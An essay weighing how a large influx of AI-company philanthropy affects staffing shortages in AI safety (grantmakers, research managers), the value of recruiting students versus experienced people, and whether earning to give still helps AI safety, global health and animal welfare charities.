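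Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates spending of $40 billion a year, assuming that the donors own about $400 billion and spend a tenth of it annually, and describes both numbers as very uncertain. If the shares lost half their value and the donors spent 5% a year, they would spend $10 billion annually.

Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. If the share were 5%, the field would receive $500 million a year in that pessimistic case, $1.85 billion at the bottom of Ransohoff's range, and $5 billion at the top. Even the lowest of these would equal about half of what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026.

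### Which workers AI safety lacks

Before a large funder gives money away, grantmakers look for projects, judge the people behind them and recommend how much to give. Coefficient's grantmakers often say that they would give more if they had more staff, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other large funders. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in her first year. Without that hire, he says, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

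She would get $30 million of existing money spent sooner. If work done next year is worth 20% less than work done now, the discount CAIS used for research, spending that money one year sooner is worth about $6 million. That is more than the London trader's household gave in ten years. By this estimate, almost any donor would do more good as a Coefficient grantmaker, provided that a dollar to AI safety does as much good as a dollar to the donor's usual charity.

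The $6 million is probably too high, though. It was calculated as if the new grantmaker's job would otherwise have gone unfilled, but Coefficient might have hired someone else nearly as good. The grants that have to wait may also be worse than the ones her colleagues have already approved. The estimate also comes from a funder that was trying to attract applicants.

Few people can get grantmaking jobs. Funders want someone who knows AI safety, judges people well and can turn down a grant applicant whose career depends on the money. They reject most candidates, even for junior posts. One more job applicant is therefore worth much less than one more grantmaker, who may be worth millions.

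Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each handles $17 million to $33 million on average, and if the money doubled, keeping the same workload would take another 30 to 60 people. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled, but funders may be unable to grow much faster without lowering their standards, because existing staff have to train the new ones. In that case, outreach that produced more candidates this year would do little to help funders give money away faster.

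Research has a similar problem. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet employers say they can't find enough senior researchers and research managers. This can happen because beginners need supervision. If the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise five juniors, it can use 500 juniors. If 2,000 people have trained for those posts, one more trainee only gives employers a slightly better choice of candidates, while one more senior researcher creates five more posts.

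Raising salaries will do less to fix a shortage of managers in AI safety than it would in an ordinary job market. The new money will help, but a higher salary doesn't give a recent graduate ten years of experience. AI safety organisations can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but to run a fellowship or manage researchers they usually want someone senior who also understands AI safety, and candidates tend to have only one of the two. A vacancy for a generalist can therefore attract hundreds of applications without producing anyone the organisation wants to hire.

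Most fellowships still train researchers, so a capable operations manager from a logistics company may find that the usual way into the field requires a research background her work never called for.

### Students and experienced people

The shortages make experienced recruits more valuable to AI safety, but those recruits can also give up more good in the jobs they leave. Suppose each junior researcher does 10 units of good a year. A new research manager who puts five unemployed juniors to work adds 50 units. If she left a health charity where she did 40 units more good than her successor, her move still adds 10 units overall. A student who beats a nearly equal rival to a junior post might add only 1 unit, so taking the post would do net harm if she gave up 2 units elsewhere.

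Students usually give up little by moving into AI safety, but that doesn't make recruiting them safe, because they also add little when they join many other applicants for the same jobs. The exception is a student who turns out to be far better than the rest, and outreach organisers can't identify her in advance with much confidence.

A manager from a gym chain could fill the same gap as the health manager, and other causes would lose much less. But she would need longer to learn about AI safety and may care less about it, which employers notice.

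Every senior researcher was once a student, so an organisation that stopped recruiting students in 2026 might regret it in 2032. But a student needs a first job to become a senior researcher, and the supply of supervisors limits the number of first jobs. Recruiting students beyond that limit doesn't add future managers. Training people already in junior posts to manage others would help more, and it takes nobody from another cause.

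### Whether AI safety still needs people who earn to give

As other funding grows, the field loses less when an AI safety donor becomes an AI safety worker. If Karnofsky was right that ten times the money does only about twice as much good, then after a tenfold rise in funding the average dollar would do a fifth as much good as before, and an extra dollar would do even less.

In *Debate*, a participant who thought enough people were already earning to give reported that basically every funder they had spoken to saw too few very exciting projects. The participant also noted that some EA members who joined AI companies early are now worth over $100 million. A $50 million donation from one of them would equal 25,000 years of donations by the median person earning to give in the 2020 survey. A graduate who wants to fund AI safety from a software salary might reasonably doubt that their donations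 would make much difference.

One reply is that early money matters more. Many Anthropic employees can't give most of their shares before spring 2027, and new foundations will then need time to hire staff and will probably begin by funding organisations that already exist. Funding a new organisation now therefore gives a donor some influence over where the large sums go later. For example, Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS offered around 120 places for summer 2026 alone.

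Coefficient was already a large funder with professional staff when it made that grant, so the example is better evidence for the value of early funding than for the value of small donors. Someone giving $20,000 would have to find the next MATS among many student projects that fail.

The argument also applies only to people who have money now. A graduate who joins a trading firm in 2026 will make her largest donations in the 2030s, after the new foundations have had years to organise. If early money matters most, outreach loses more by recruiting a 45-year-old donor than by recruiting a student who plans to donate later.

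Individuals can also fund politics in ways that foundations can't. American charitable foundations may not support candidates, and the law limits their funding of lobbying. An individual can give a candidate for Congress up to $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A hundred donors can therefore give one candidate $700,000, a hundred times what a billionaire can give directly. However, a billionaire can also spend unlimited amounts through independent groups.

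This makes the number of American donors important, but it's a weak reason to earn to give. A safety researcher on an ordinary salary can also give $2,000, so a donor who takes a safety job can keep giving. High earners matter more to groups that lobby full-time, which need large donations that aren't tax-deductible.

I am more persuaded by a third reply, that AI safety needs money that doesn't come from AI companies. An organisation that tests OpenAI's models would damage its credibility by relying on the OpenAI Foundation for funding, and a group that campaigns for strict regulation of Anthropic might not want to depend on donors who hold Anthropic shares. Coefficient probably supplied well over half of the field's money through 2024, so the field also depended heavily on one funder. Independent money should become more valuable as the new foundations start making grants, even though early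 money will become less so.

A participant in *Debate* wanted EA to have more members who are thoughtful, give their own money and don't rely on EA for a salary, because such people improve the community's thinking. Outreach that turns these donors into employees of organisations funded by Coefficient removes some of the people best placed to criticise Coefficient, a loss that wouldn't show up in any count of dollars or research hours.

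### Donors to global health and animal welfare

The new money for AI safety does not replace donations for malaria nets. If someone who would have donated to a malaria net charity gives up her salary to work on AI, the charity loses her donation however much Coefficient spends on AI safety.

The windfall could even lead evaluators to underestimate that loss. Suppose an AI safety employer short of money would give up a junior hire for $90,000. After the windfall, it has plenty of money but still can't find staff, so it would want $270,000. If an extra dollar now does only a third as much good in AI safety, the hire is worth the same as before, and the price tripled because the employer's dollars became less useful. An evaluator who missed this might conclude that the hire now justifies losing three times as much in donations to malaria charities.

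Global health could still use a great deal of money. In *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that the world could spend $50 billion a year of the new philanthropy effectively. Its suggestions include malaria nets, treatment for severely malnourished children, and new vaccines for diseases of the poor. If so, donors could put all $37 billion a year of Ransohoff's lower estimate to good use in such work. A development think tank has reasons to be optimistic about development spending, and the fiftieth billion would surely do less good than the first. But a donor who leaves global health in 2026 takes away money that charities would spend on the first few billion dollars' worth of opportunities.

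The aid cuts of 2025 should have made donors to global health more valuable. When a government stops paying for a clinic's drugs, private donations may be all that keeps some patients alive. But the cuts may have made workers less valuable, because they put experienced health staff out of work, which makes it easier for a charity that still has money to replace a manager who leaves for AI safety. Both effects have limits, since small donors can't rebuild a national HIV programme and people who lose their jobs may leave global health before a charity can hire them.

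Some of the AI money will reach these causes. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for this kind of work in future. KSL reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared for a surge in donations. Recipients need a mobile phone, so GiveDirectly found investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, says he is cautiously optimistic but doesn't know what will happen.

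The example of GiveDirectly's phones shows that a health or poverty charity can't absorb a tenfold increase in donations without people who can manage suppliers, hire staff and keep track of the money. AI safety organisations want the same people. If the windfall is as large as Ransohoff expects, experienced managers will become more valuable in every cause, and drawing one away from GiveDirectly will do more harm than it does now.

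Animal welfare may depend more on individual donors. In *Debate*, one participant said that about $30,000 can start a new animal charity or pay a full-time employee at an effective charity in a poorer country. A donor who gives $20,000 a year covers two-thirds of that. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects quite a lot of new support for animal advocacy from AI wealth and thinks midsize donors will have an outsize role. He says EA organisations have learned not to depend on one funder. They have had good reason to, because Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money, has stopped funding some of the smaller causes Coefficient used to support.

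Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities for neglected causes such as wild animals have been talking to potential donors at AI companies. Many AI researchers have ties to EA, which pays unusual attention to such causes. Those ties make them promising donors for animal charities and also easy for AI safety organisations to reach.

Outreach could divert large donations from other causes even if nobody changes jobs. Anthropic agreed to match pledges that employees made before the end of September to causes of their choice, adding three dollars per dollar for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. If a talk on AI risk persuaded a longer-serving employee to give $100,000 to AI safety instead of animal charities, those charities would lose her $100,000 and the $300,000 match.

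### Whether enough people earn to give

*Debate* discussed whether the 15% of 2024 survey respondents who were earning to give was enough. The strongest argument that it was came from a participant who cited funders' complaint about a lack of exciting projects. If billions of dollars are already unspent for lack of good projects, another person who could start or run one would help more than another donor, who would add to the unspent money. The participant also said that direct work exposes people to good giving opportunities, and that most of those earning to give weren't trying very hard to earn.

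Participants on the other side argued that money is the main bottleneck for the best charities in global health and animal welfare, while far more people want to work at EA organisations than they can employ. Someone who narrowly wins such a job may add little by taking it, whereas her donations would have been additional funding if she had earned to give instead.

Both sides have a good case, but about different causes. The complaint about projects fits AI safety best, and the complaint about money fits global health and animal welfare. A single percentage for all of EA hides this difference. If a donor to animal charities becomes a junior AI safety researcher, animal welfare loses money it needs, while AI safety gains another junior applicant when it already has many. If the same donor becomes a grantmaker or an experienced research manager, AI safety gains the kind of worker it lacks.

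The participants also argued about how many people are suited to direct work. One doubted that nearly everyone in a movement could have a job in it that is better than earning to give, and compared EA with religions, which employ only a small share of their believers as clergy. Another replied that most useful jobs aren't at EA organisations, that a congressional staffer can do a lot of good, and that earning a large salary is hard too. This reply weakens the comparison with clergy, but it doesn't help a recruit who will only consider working at the few dozen best-known AI safety organisations.

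Another participant strongly opposed asking people in direct work to leave it for well-paid jobs, but thought that people who weren't in direct work should start earning to give, ideally after ruling direct work out. Outreach programmes reject thousands of applicants in the second group. If 5% of the roughly 2,080 people whom MATS turned away for summer 2026 started giving $2,000 a year, charities would gain about $208,000 annually. If they each gave $20,000, charities would gain about $2.1 million. Programmes could mention donating as a serious option in their rejection emails at almost no cost.
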